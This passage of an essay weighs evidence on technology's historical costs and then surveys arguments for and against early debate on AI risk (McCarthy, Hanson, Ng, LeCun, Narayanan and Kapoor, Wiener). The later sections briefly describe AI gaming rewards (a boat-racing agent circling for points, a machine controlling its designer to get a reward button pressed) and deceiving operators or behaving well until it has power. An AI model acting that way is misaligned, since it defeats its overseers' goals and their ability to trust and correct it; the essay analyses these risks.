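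The best-known figures on urban deaths exaggerate the harm. The Peel Web, a site on British history, reproduces a table from 1842 in which the average age at death for labourers was 15 in Liverpool and 39 in rural Rutland. Average age at death understates life expectancy in a fast-growing town. Such a town has many young children, so many of its dead will be young even if each child is as safe as a child in the country. A better estimate, by Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998), is that life expectancy in large provincial cities fell from 35 in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s.

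*Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) compared British, European and American cities with some rural populations. It confirmed that death rates rose in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, but found that the rise was milder than earlier historians had thought and not confined to industrial towns. The rise affected young children most and coincided with a more virulent form of scarlet fever. Towns had also been deadly long before factories. A larger share of infants seems to have died in seventeenth-century York, which had about 12,000 people, than in Liverpool in the 1840s. Factories therefore account for only part of the high mortality in factory towns.

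Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, combined income, health, working time and inequality into one measure of English welfare. This measure fell in the late eighteenth century as people worked longer hours. AIER, a free-market research institute in the United States, emphasises that it then rose by 39 per cent between 1800 and 1850, more than the 32 per cent increase in output per head. By this measure, the loss lasted about two generations. However, a composite figure depends on the weight given to each part, and according to an LSE article (2022), the separate indicators leave it unclear whether the English were better off by 1850.

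Defenders of industry can also argue that, because the population of England and Wales doubled between 1801 and 1851, workers in 1850 should perhaps be compared with those in an equally crowded country without factories. Ireland, which had much less industry, lost about a million people to famine and disease after 1845. British policy and landlords share the blame, but it is hard to argue that having less industry helped Ireland.

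Vaccination, clean surgery and refrigeration helped their first users almost at once, so not every major technology begins with a period of harm. Farming and factories did, perhaps because they changed who held power over whom, and landowners, rulers and employers could take much of the early gain. But these are only two cases, and people who argue that major new technologies generally do harm at first tend to start from them because they fit the pattern.

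### Whether people feel better off

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin compared surveys in which people had rated their own happiness. Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole were no happier in 1970 than just after the Second World War, despite having become much richer. The Easterlin paradox is that richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time, but a country's people do not become happier as their incomes rise over many years. Easterlin argued that people judge their income against what others have, so they do not feel richer when everyone's income rises.

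In the General Social Survey, about three in ten Americans called themselves "very happy" in both 1972 and 2018, though output per head roughly doubled over that period.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones, that growth tends to raise satisfaction, and that there is no income beyond which the benefit stops. In their later work with Daniel Sacks, the increase in life satisfaction is about 0.35 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. A doubling of income would then go with a rise of

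0.35 × ln 2 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations,

which would take someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th percentile. Because the relationship is logarithmic, an extra $1,000 matters far more to a poor family than to a rich one, but every doubling counts equally.

Stevenson and Wolfers also reexamined Japan, which had been the paradox's most striking example because satisfaction seemed flat through decades of rapid growth. They found that the surveyors had changed the wording of the question several times, and that satisfaction had mostly risen with income during periods when the wording stayed the same. They accepted that the United States remained an exception.

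Easterlin replied that happiness and income rise and fall together in booms and recessions, so in a study covering only a few years, a recovery can look like lasting progress. In *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010), he and his colleagues followed 37 countries for 12 to 34 years and found no significant link between long-run growth and happiness. In China, consumption per head increased about fourfold between 1990 and 2010. On the figures of his critics Stevenson and Wolfers, that should have raised satisfaction by about half a standard deviation (0.35 × ln 4 ≈ 0.49), but surveys showed no such increase. Easterlin's team blamed unemployment and the loss of guaranteed jobs and welfare. If they were right, higher incomes may well have raised satisfaction while these changes lowered it by as much.

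In a more recent paper, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argue that people reinterpret the survey scale as their circumstances improve, so that a seven out of ten today describes a better life than a seven did in the 1950s. They corrected for this shift using old American surveys that had also asked people to rate their past lives, and estimated that Americans' wellbeing had risen substantially by the early 2000s. But the correction depends on people's memories, and someone who wants to believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

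Even where money makes people happier, its effect on daily mood is small. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) analysed happiness reports that more than 33,000 working Americans gave on their phones during the day. Median happiness differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. The study compared people with different incomes, so it does not show what would happen if everyone's income rose.

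The sceptic's strongest evidence comes from communities with little money. Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities around the world. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, similar to many rich countries, although community averages ranged from 5.1 to 8.6. Many of these people have some modern medicines and tools, so the survey does not show how satisfied people would be without technology. But it makes it hard to claim that people need a modern income to be satisfied with life.

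Happiness surveys don't include people who died young. Because people live much longer than in 1950, a newborn today could expect 59 per cent more years of happiness even if average happiness had not changed. Parents who rate their lives at seven today are also much less likely to have lost a child than parents with the same rating were then. The Easterlin paradox is a good reason to doubt that growth in rich countries adds much to happiness, but it does little to diminish the gains in survival.

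### Costs left out of the account

Some costs that critics call hidden are already in the usual statistics. Life expectancy reflects deaths from dirty air and war, so subtracting those deaths from a gain in life expectancy would count them twice. But it does not include harm to animals or future harm to people from climate change.

Farmed animals are the largest omission by number. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about 76 billion of them chickens, according to data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 1961, the first year in the data, the number of chickens was below seven billion. Technology made this increase possible through fast-growing breeds, antibiotics, heated sheds and cheap grain grown with synthetic nitrogen. Birds of these breeds suffer. When Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined 51,000 British meat chickens at about 40 days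 old, more than a quarter had trouble walking. Fish are killed in even larger numbers. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that fishing fleets caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019, and with colleagues they estimate that between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019.

How much this matters depends on how much a chicken's life counts. If each of the 76 billion birds lives for only six weeks, together they live about 8.7 billion years annually, or roughly one chicken-year for every human alive. If a bad chicken-year counts a tenth as much as a bad human year, the harm to weigh against technology's benefits would be equivalent to 870 million bad human years every year. If it counts a thousandth as much, the equivalent would be under nine million.

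A defender of technology might reply that we know little about what chickens feel, or that people could keep modern medicine and give up factory farms. The second reply is good advice for the future, but an account of technology's effects so far should still include the animals.

Air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, according to the Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025*. About 2.8 million of those deaths were from smoke in the home, mostly from cooking with wood, dung, charcoal and coal, and many of those people died because they lacked a gas or electric stove. Estimates of the deaths due to fossil fuels vary widely. Erin McDuffie and colleagues (2021) estimated about one million a year, whereas Jos Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) estimated 5.1 million, because they assumed that fine particles are more dangerous and attributed more of them to fossil fuels.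 Even the lower figure is a serious harm, but the same fuels ran the pumps, hospitals and fertiliser plants behind the gains. Fossil fuels should therefore be compared with a cleaner way of getting that energy, and for much of the twentieth century there was none on the scale required.

Leaded petrol is a clearer loss, since engines could have run on other fuels and additives. The Consilience Project, a group that writes about risks to civilisation, opens its essay *Development in Progress* with this example. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Lead damages children's brains, yet the last country to ban it in car fuel did so in 2021. The essay cites an estimate that lead exposure caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. The Global Burden of Disease study, a large international study of causes of death,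 put the figure for that year below one million. Lead also reaches people from paint, pipes, cookware and batteries, so petrol accounts for only part of either number.

Climate damage reverses the usual order of transition harm, because the people who burned the fuel benefited first and later generations are harmed, some of them already. Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) attributed 37 per cent of heat-related deaths at 732 locations between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused warming. Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that by 2100, under very high emissions, the toll would be equivalent to 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people, including what people spend to protect themselves. That would be equivalent to 7.3 million deaths a year in a world of ten billion, though emissions now look unlikely to rise so far.

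Estimates of the economic damage are even less settled. In December 2025 the journal Nature retracted a widely quoted study that projected a 19 per cent loss of world income by mid-century, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result. Since most of the damage is still to come, nobody can yet say what the net value of fossil fuels is.

Industrial war has killed more people than any earlier kind. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million, about 3 per cent of everyone alive. Yet the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) probably killed at least a fifth of the people in the German lands, largely through hunger and disease, and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed 20 million or more, with only limited use of modern arms. The violence among the Hiwi did not depend on industry. Factories, railways and aircraft have let states kill more people in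 less time, but it is much less clear that they raised a person's lifetime risk of violent death. Nuclear weapons have raised the number of people who could die in a single war, and past deaths do not measure that danger.

### The choice of measures

*Development in Progress* makes a more general criticism, accusing optimists of "cherry-picking" figures for life expectancy, extreme poverty, schooling and violence from a far more ambiguous body of data. It acknowledges that technology has brought benefits, and that few people would choose surgery without anaesthetic or bring back smallpox. But it objects that people call an invention progress as soon as it achieves its purpose, before anyone has added up its side effects.

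The charge is strongest on poverty. The Consilience Project says that poverty barely changed in thirty years if the line is set at $6.85 a day instead of the much lower line for extreme poverty. That is true of the number of people below the line, which has stayed around 3.5 billion, but their share of humanity fell from about 70 per cent in 1990 to less than half. The essay also notes that about as many people are extremely poor today as in 1800, when the world's population was around one billion. The number of poor people is the right measure of how much misery exists, but the share is more relevant to a newborn's prospects.

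Critics also object that measuring poverty in dollars ignores what people once got from common land, hunting and their own gardens. Modern household surveys try to value home-grown food, but no such surveys exist for 1800, so historians have to guess what a family lost when a landlord fenced off the common. Long-run poverty figures probably overstate the improvement where people lost land or forest as they moved into wage work.

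The essay's argument about life expectancy is weaker. It is right that fewer infant deaths explain a large part of the increase, but it also says that early humans who survived childhood had vastly better chances of reaching what now counts as old age. Their chances were better than a newborn's, but Gurven and Kaplan found that a 15-year-old forager could expect to live to only about 53. The essay also says there is little evidence that people spend their extra years in good health. WHO estimates that between 2000 and 2019 life expectancy rose by 6.3 years and healthy life expectancy by 5.4, so most of the added time was healthy, although the average person also spent nearly a year longer in poor health.

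The essay is also selective. It cites the real decline in American life expectancy after 2014, but by 2024 life expectancy had recovered to a record 79 years. It says that deaths in armed conflict doubled in 2022 largely because of the war in Europe, but researchers at Uppsala University counted more battle deaths that year in Ethiopia than in Ukraine. On schooling, it weighs the worldwide spread of literacy against falling test scores in rich countries and the loss of aristocratic private tutoring, which very few people ever had.

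The essay also proposes a standard that no technology could meet. For a change to count as progress, people must identify and deal with its side effects "as far as reasonably possible", yet the essay says that listing all the relevant effects is close to impossible. A critic can then always point to some harm that nobody has looked for. If such unknown harms count, unknown benefits should too. The practical lesson is narrower than the essay's standard. Anyone who says that technology has been good should say for whom, over what period and by what measure.

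| Whose welfare | Period | Verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early farmers in Europe | The first few thousand years of farming | Probably worse | Some of the decline in height came before farming |
| Young children in British towns | 1820s to 1840s | Worse | Scarlet fever may explain much of it |
| The English on average | 1800 to 1850 | Probably better | Depends on how much weight health and leisure get |
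| Americans, by reported happiness | 1972 to 2018 | No clear change | People may have reinterpreted the scale |
| Humanity, by length of life | 1800 to today | Much better | How much of the gain technology caused |
| Humans and farmed animals together | 1961 to today | Could be negative | How much a chicken's suffering counts |

Better data could change several of these verdicts. More skeletons might show whether farming itself stunted people, and a longer series of surveys might settle the dispute over happiness. But data alone can't resolve the last row. Since 1961, child deaths have fallen sharply and the number of chickens slaughtered each year has grown more than tenfold, and two people who agree on both numbers can still disagree about whether the world has improved.

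## The case for waiting until there are systems to examine

On 21 April 1972, about two months before the Serbelloni meeting, John McCarthy wrote to its organiser, Donald Michie, to explain the position he would take there. He thought people could probably write programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but that this would take fundamental discoveries and perhaps a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. It might happen in five years or five hundred. He wrote that policy on such machines "can wait till we know more about it". He also doubted that the conference would be much use, since the participants might just waste each other's time.

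### McCarthy's two reasons

McCarthy gave two reasons for putting off policy. People who understand AI well enough to build it will know much more about the consequences of different policies. And once they have an intelligent system, they can ask it what each policy would do.

The first reason depends on how people build the system. McCarthy wanted researchers to work out the nature of intelligence and then program computers accordingly, and anyone who succeeded that way would understand the result. But he also described a system that improves itself without any human understanding the improvements, which he thought could be dangerous without precautions. If programmers set a machine to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. McCarthy considered the existing attempts too primitive to be dangerous, which was fair in 1972. Still,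 his first reason fails for any system of this kind, because its makers can produce it without understanding it. Today's language models are closer to this kind of system than to the kind he preferred, because developers train them by automatically adjusting billions of numbers and can't simply read from those numbers how a model works.

Even builders who understood the machine perfectly might not foresee its effects on society, just as the engineers who understood petrol engines did not foresee the smog in Los Angeles. They might also have little time to use what they learned. McCarthy predicted in the same letter that a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. If he was right, a government that waited for human-level AI before making policy might have only a few years before it faced something far more capable.

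His second reason, asking the machine, makes sense for the kind of program he hoped for, one that has no ambitions and tells people how to achieve their goals. People could also check some of its answers, as they can check a proof they could never have found. But they can't establish that a system is trustworthy by asking it, because a machine that manipulates its designer would give whatever answer got the button pressed. They also can't ask a system whether to build it, since they have to decide that before it exists.

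The reward button is also evidence that people can say something useful before there is a system to examine. McCarthy described the problem in one sentence long before anyone could test it, and AI researchers still study it.

### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a more detailed case for waiting in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and a 2022 essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. He expects AI to become a big part of the world and eventually to deserve a good deal of thought. But he thinks people should normally wait until a technology exists in some substantial form, because by then they will know more about it and have more to spend. In his view, anyone who wants to start earlier has to show why AI is an exception.

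Hanson first claims that controlling a technology depends on knowing its details. Engineers who design a nuclear plant consider accidents that have never happened. They go through each component, and each pair of components, and ask what would follow if it failed. But they need a design to do this. Hanson asks us to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or addiction to social media. They could have done almost nothing useful, and it would have been absurd for them to build an academic field to study these problems.

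This example works only if advanced AI is about as remote from us as nuclear weapons were from the year 1000. Hanson accepts that people should start building a field early enough for it to be ready about when it is needed. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. Someone who expected it within twenty years could agree with everything he says about detail and still want to start at once. So his estimate of the date matters at least as much as his general point about control.

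Next, he argues that people usually notice problems in time. Car crashes are small and frequent, so people could wait to see some before working out how to prevent them. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company might ignore its investors, which would be worse, but he points out that owners already face the same risk with human managers. Competition between firms and between armies limits the damage, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders.

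Insurance is the weakest part of this case. It works for car and aircraft crashes, but no insurer could pay for a disaster large enough to bankrupt it and kill its customers. Hanson doesn't claim such disasters are impossible. He says people rarely have to anticipate a problem without ever having seen a small example of it, and that the big question about AI is how many of its problems will be like that.

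His answer rests on the assumption that AI progress is not very lumpy, meaning that it comes in many small steps and not in a few large jumps. The opposing view, which he attributes mainly to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a few breakthroughs could suddenly give one system powers far beyond all the others. Hanson agrees that in such a world people would have to prepare in advance, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose that AI will arrive all at once, at an unpredictable moment, after an average wait of two centuries. The chance of its arriving in any given year is then 1 in 200, and the chance over thirty years is

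1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14.

If progress is smooth instead, and takes two centuries give or take 10 per cent, nothing decisive will happen for 180 years. The average wait is the same in both cases, but if progress is not smooth, the 14 per cent chance of a decisive advance within a generation is a good reason to prepare now.

Hanson's evidence for smooth progress comes from earlier innovation. The best locomotives improved fairly steadily from about 1800, with no single jump making up much of the total gain. In every academic field, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. Hanson also cites an analysis in which AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was on trend for the computing power involved, though he grants that it looks like a jump when progress is plotted by date.

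The last example supports his case less than he suggests. A company can decide to spend ten times as much on computing next year, so even if progress is steady for each unit of computing added, it can happen too quickly for anyone relying on a warning to respond. Citations are also indirect evidence, because they reflect how researchers assign credit, which may differ from how much each discovery improved a machine.

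A smooth rise in ability can also have sudden consequences. The range of aircraft increased gradually, but there was still a first year in which one could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Hanson's own account of human origins is similar. He thinks that modest improvements on the chimpanzee brain, such as better imitation and finer motor control, took our ancestors past the threshold for accumulating culture, which let humans advance far beyond other animals. He could reply that culture took a very long time to build up, so an observer would have had plenty of warning. Even so, gradual progress in abilities doesn't guarantee that their effects will also be gradual.

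Hanson has said what would change his mind. If switching to a better architecture, the overall design of a system, typically improved performance by 10 per cent, he would see no cause for alarm. If it improved performance a hundredfold, one team could suddenly leave everyone else behind. Researchers could test this by building systems with different architectures and putting the same effort into each. (How his expectations and McCarthy's have fared since is a matter for the record of capable AI.)

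### What the saved money could buy

Hanson also argues that money invested now, and not spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5 per cent a year above inflation, one unit grows in thirty years to

1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3 units.

But research spending goes mostly to wages, which also rise. If researchers' pay grew by 1.5 per cent a year above inflation, the fund would buy about 2.8 times as much research as it could today. At a return of 2 per cent, it would buy only 16 per cent more. The gain from waiting therefore depends heavily on the rate of return. It also depends on somebody, such as a foundation, investing the money, because a grant that goes to something else this year earns nothing for AI research in thirty years.

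A foundation's money may also be less useful if it is saved for later. If the danger becomes obvious, governments and companies will presumably pay for research themselves, and the foundation's savings will add little to a budget they could have largely supplied when hardly anyone else was paying.

What money can't buy later is elapsed time. Suppose that a research programme would take ten years, and that half of this consists of steps that have to follow one another, such as training students or waiting for one experiment before designing the next. With 2.8 times as many people to share the other half, the programme would take

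5 + 5/2.8 ≈ 6.8 years,

and even with unlimited staff it would take five. If clear warning came only four years ahead, no amount of saving would have been enough. Hanson's view is that solving problems depends mostly on the total resources that people devote to them, and for many problems he is probably right. A company that needs to find ordinary faults in a program can hire more testers. But a study of how children develop over twenty years with AI companions takes twenty years whatever its budget, and governments may need as long to learn to trust each other's inspections. *Radical Optionality* makes the same point about building the institutions to govern AI, an argument that belongs to the case for starting early.

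Hanson thinks that even when it is the wrong time to work on a problem, some people should be asking whether the time has come, and they can't judge that without working on the problem a little. He says a dozen people might be enough and a hundred probably would be. He also suggests a tracking system that would tell others when to begin. It could use a survey that has rated the automation of about 800 kinds of American job over twenty years, and in that data he found little change in which jobs were automated or why. He admits that such data would track AI's ordinary economic effects and not the extreme possibilities. People who watched only the labour market might therefore miss an AI that had become very good at deceiving its operators but had not yet replaced any workers.

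With this allowance, Hanson's disagreement with people who favour early debate is largely about numbers. He accepts that deliberation should never stop completely.

### Too early to worry

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known short version of the case for waiting. He said in a 2015 interview that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" (reproduced in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*). *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post that quotes him at greater length, includes his explanation that overpopulation might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but that it was not productive to work on it now. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he admitted that robots might one day be intelligent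 enough to worry about (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

Overpopulation suits Ng's comparison because it would come long after the first settlers arrived, and everyone would see it coming. But if a spacecraft carries living microbes to Mars, scientists may never be able to tell whether life they later find there is native. That problem has to be prevented in advance, so NASA sterilised its two Viking landers with heat before launching them in 1975. Whether Ng's comparison holds for AI depends on whether its dangers build up slowly and visibly or have to be dealt with before there are advanced systems to examine.

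Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar argument while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debate about existential risk was very premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn even as well as a cat. In a post on X in May 2024, he compared calls for urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to calls in 1925 for urgent work on controlling airliners that could carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He wrote that decades of careful engineering had made jets safe.

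The history of jets supports him up to a point. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue much sooner than its makers had expected. Engineers already knew about metal fatigue, but only tests on a real aircraft showed how serious it was in the Comet. However, 56 people died in the two crashes, and this way of learning worked because the authorities could ground the remaining aircraft. People can also learn about AI by trial and error, as long as they survive the errors and can still switch the system off.

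Neither man has changed his mind much. Ng said in 2023 that he couldn't see how AI would cause human extinction, and in 2024 he opposed a California safety bill, arguing that legislators should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of AI, because he considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right that language models will never match people's general abilities, some of them could still be capable enough to do great harm.

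In *If and Then*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to a habit of reasoning in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. People begin a sentence with a mere possibility and end it with a demand for immediate attention. One example is that if machines could one day read thoughts, then we need to protect the privacy of the brain. By the end of the sentence, the possibility is treated as fact. Nordmann accused the philosopher Nick Bostrom of something similar for arguing that, since nobody can be sure human-level AI is impossible or thousands of years away, people should consider the possibility that it will arrive within 50 years. In Nordmann's view, this excuses people from giving evidence for their claims.

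He is right that being unable to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen. But Bostrom only needed to show that AI within 50 years was likely enough to justify some thought, and a 5 per cent chance might do that.

Later research has weakened one of Nordmann's own examples. Paralysed patients could spell out words through brain implants at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 four years later. The draft minutes of a workshop projected that such devices might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that nothing in this trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts as in speech. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The projection was too optimistic but proved a better guide than his disbelief. He was right about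 the mechanism, since the implants pick up attempts to speak rather than thoughts in general. Colorado extended its privacy law to data from the nervous system in 2024, so within 17 years legislators were addressing the question he had thought premature. It is unclear whether the philosophers' early papers helped the legislators.

Nordmann accepts some foresight. He contrasts mind-reading machines with global warming, where people first became convinced that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. Forecasts of warming don't assume any breakthroughs, because they extrapolate from physical processes already under way. By this standard, people may debate the dangers of AI early if they can extrapolate those dangers from existing systems and research programmes.

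### Does early talk do harm?

The arguments so far concern whether early debate can achieve anything. A separate objection is that it does harm by drawing attention away from present problems. A person can hold either objection without the other, believing that we know quite a lot about future AI but that debating it now does too much harm, or that the debate is useless but harmless.

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. He wrote that while ethicists discussed machines that might read minds, they neglected deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes already altered patients' movements and moods. Nordmann and Rip (2009) added in *Mind the gap revisited* that ethicists lend credibility to a technology's promises by worrying about them, and that this is why its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for ethical debate. This resembles Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype.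 Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to question how plausible the promises were, which is itself a form of early debate. The technology-assessment scholar Armin Grunwald also saw a place for speculation about future technologies, provided nobody mistook it for applied ethics.

People who object that talk of AI risk is a distraction disagree about what it distracts from. Ng said at a 2015 summit that the worst case was widespread unemployment (InformationWeek, *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work*). Two years later, he said people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) were more worried about inequality and about companies and governments using AI to gain power. They were answering a public statement that called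 the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and objected that some of the industry leaders who signed it were also proposing rules that would entrench their own position. Hanson thinks AI risk takes up too much of the attention people give to the long-term future, and wants more of them to study other futures. Ng and Lazar's group would move that attention to the present, so even if the objection is right, it doesn't settle what people should discuss instead.

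It also assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but much weaker evidence about research grants or a legislature's timetable, where money or time spent on one subject is unavailable for another.

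Some people who are sceptical about the distant risks still want them included in the debate. Conitzer (2017), in *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality*, asked whether speculation about superintelligence might discredit work on nearer problems such as biased algorithms. He doubted that human-level AI would come soon, but wanted those who worried about it to have a place in the discussion, partly because some of the most impressive recent advances had come from people with very high hopes for AI. Despite their objections, Lazar and his co-authors endorsed the precautionary principle and concrete steps to anticipate harms that had not yet occurred.

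Hanson raises another possible harm. Enthusiasts for space colonisation have been saying for fifty years that the time is now, he argues, so people may not listen when the time comes. Warnings about robots could have the same effect. But the damage comes from predicting that something will happen soon. Hanson himself notes that an engineer who says only that a pipe could break loses no credibility if the pipe holds. His worry is a better reason to state probabilities and dates carefully than to keep quiet.

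### Preparing without restricting

Arvind Narayanan, one of Lazar's co-authors, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a case for waiting that requires a lot of work in the meantime. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because firms have to turn new methods into products and people then have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it.

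They classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out the danger. It is a good example of the value of waiting for evidence, but astronomers could take those measurements because others had built telescopes and search programmes years before anyone saw this asteroid.

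Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no organisation would trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. The danger is a system that behaves well until it has power, and they acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard this as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it. But one of their own examples shows how much testing can miss. Microsoft's developers apparently didn't anticipate that people would have long conversations with the early Bing chatbot, and it behaved erratically when they did. If testers overlooked something so obvious, it is hard to be confident that they would catch a system that was trying to deceive them.

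They oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download. They think governments could not enforce it for long, and that it would leave many applications dependent on a few companies' models, so one flaw could affect them all. They prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm when it comes. For example, companies can filter out fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Other measures include whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting and research into risks. Most of these measures would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent, but they admit that encouraging open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

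*AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier one. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss each other's work, notes that the case against early restriction doesn't apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

In a sequel, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought the dangers of AI justified restricting what companies could release. They agreed that misuse was a real risk and qualified their own case by acknowledging that slow adoption does not stop attackers, who need no approval from a cautious organisation. They are confident about misuse instead because they think defenders get more out of AI than attackers do. They point out that tools for finding software flaws outperformed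 people for years and were free to everyone, yet came to be used mainly for defence. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They argue that restrictions can't delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for long, because open models lag only months behind the best closed ones, and that governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. They concede that governments have so far done little of this. A small hospital with outdated computers can't replace them in a few months, so someone has to plan and pay for the work before the attacks begin. So their case for putting off most restrictions on AI models depends on governments starting this work early.

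## The case for debating early

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, he attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. People who believed this, he said, also assumed that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He published the lecture in the journal Science as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

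His main example was a program that played draughts. It gave a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and chose the move with the highest total. It periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit what had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

### Speed and purpose

Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but they might not do so until long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would be useless. An off switch doesn't help if people learn too late that they need to use it, just as working brakes don't help a driver who reacts too slowly. For example, the owner of an automatic bottle factory could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

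Wiener also worried that people would give machines the wrong purpose. He expected armies to let learning machines decide when to fire missiles. Programmers would have to train such a machine on war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it on those. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people who start a machine they can't stop must give it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

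The two dangers make each other worse. People can limit the damage from a wrong purpose if they notice it and stop the machine in time, which is harder when the machine is too fast to supervise. A machine that fast may still do no harm if its purpose is right.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in Science that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He allowed that networks of artificial neurons might be an exception, because nobody would know their internal connections and they might behave unpredictably. He did not consider them a threat, because the largest anyone could build were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. But he thought that if practical ones ever appeared, people would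 have to examine the implications much more closely than he or Wiener had.

Samuel made a good case that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't need them to have one. The war machine is dangerous because it follows its rules. Samuel wrote every rule in his own program and still failed to foresee the moves that beat him, so knowing a program's rules isn't enough to predict what it will do. He also made an exception for artificial neural networks, which developers now use to build the leading AI systems.

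Both of Wiener's warnings have since come true on a small scale. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff looked for the fault, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

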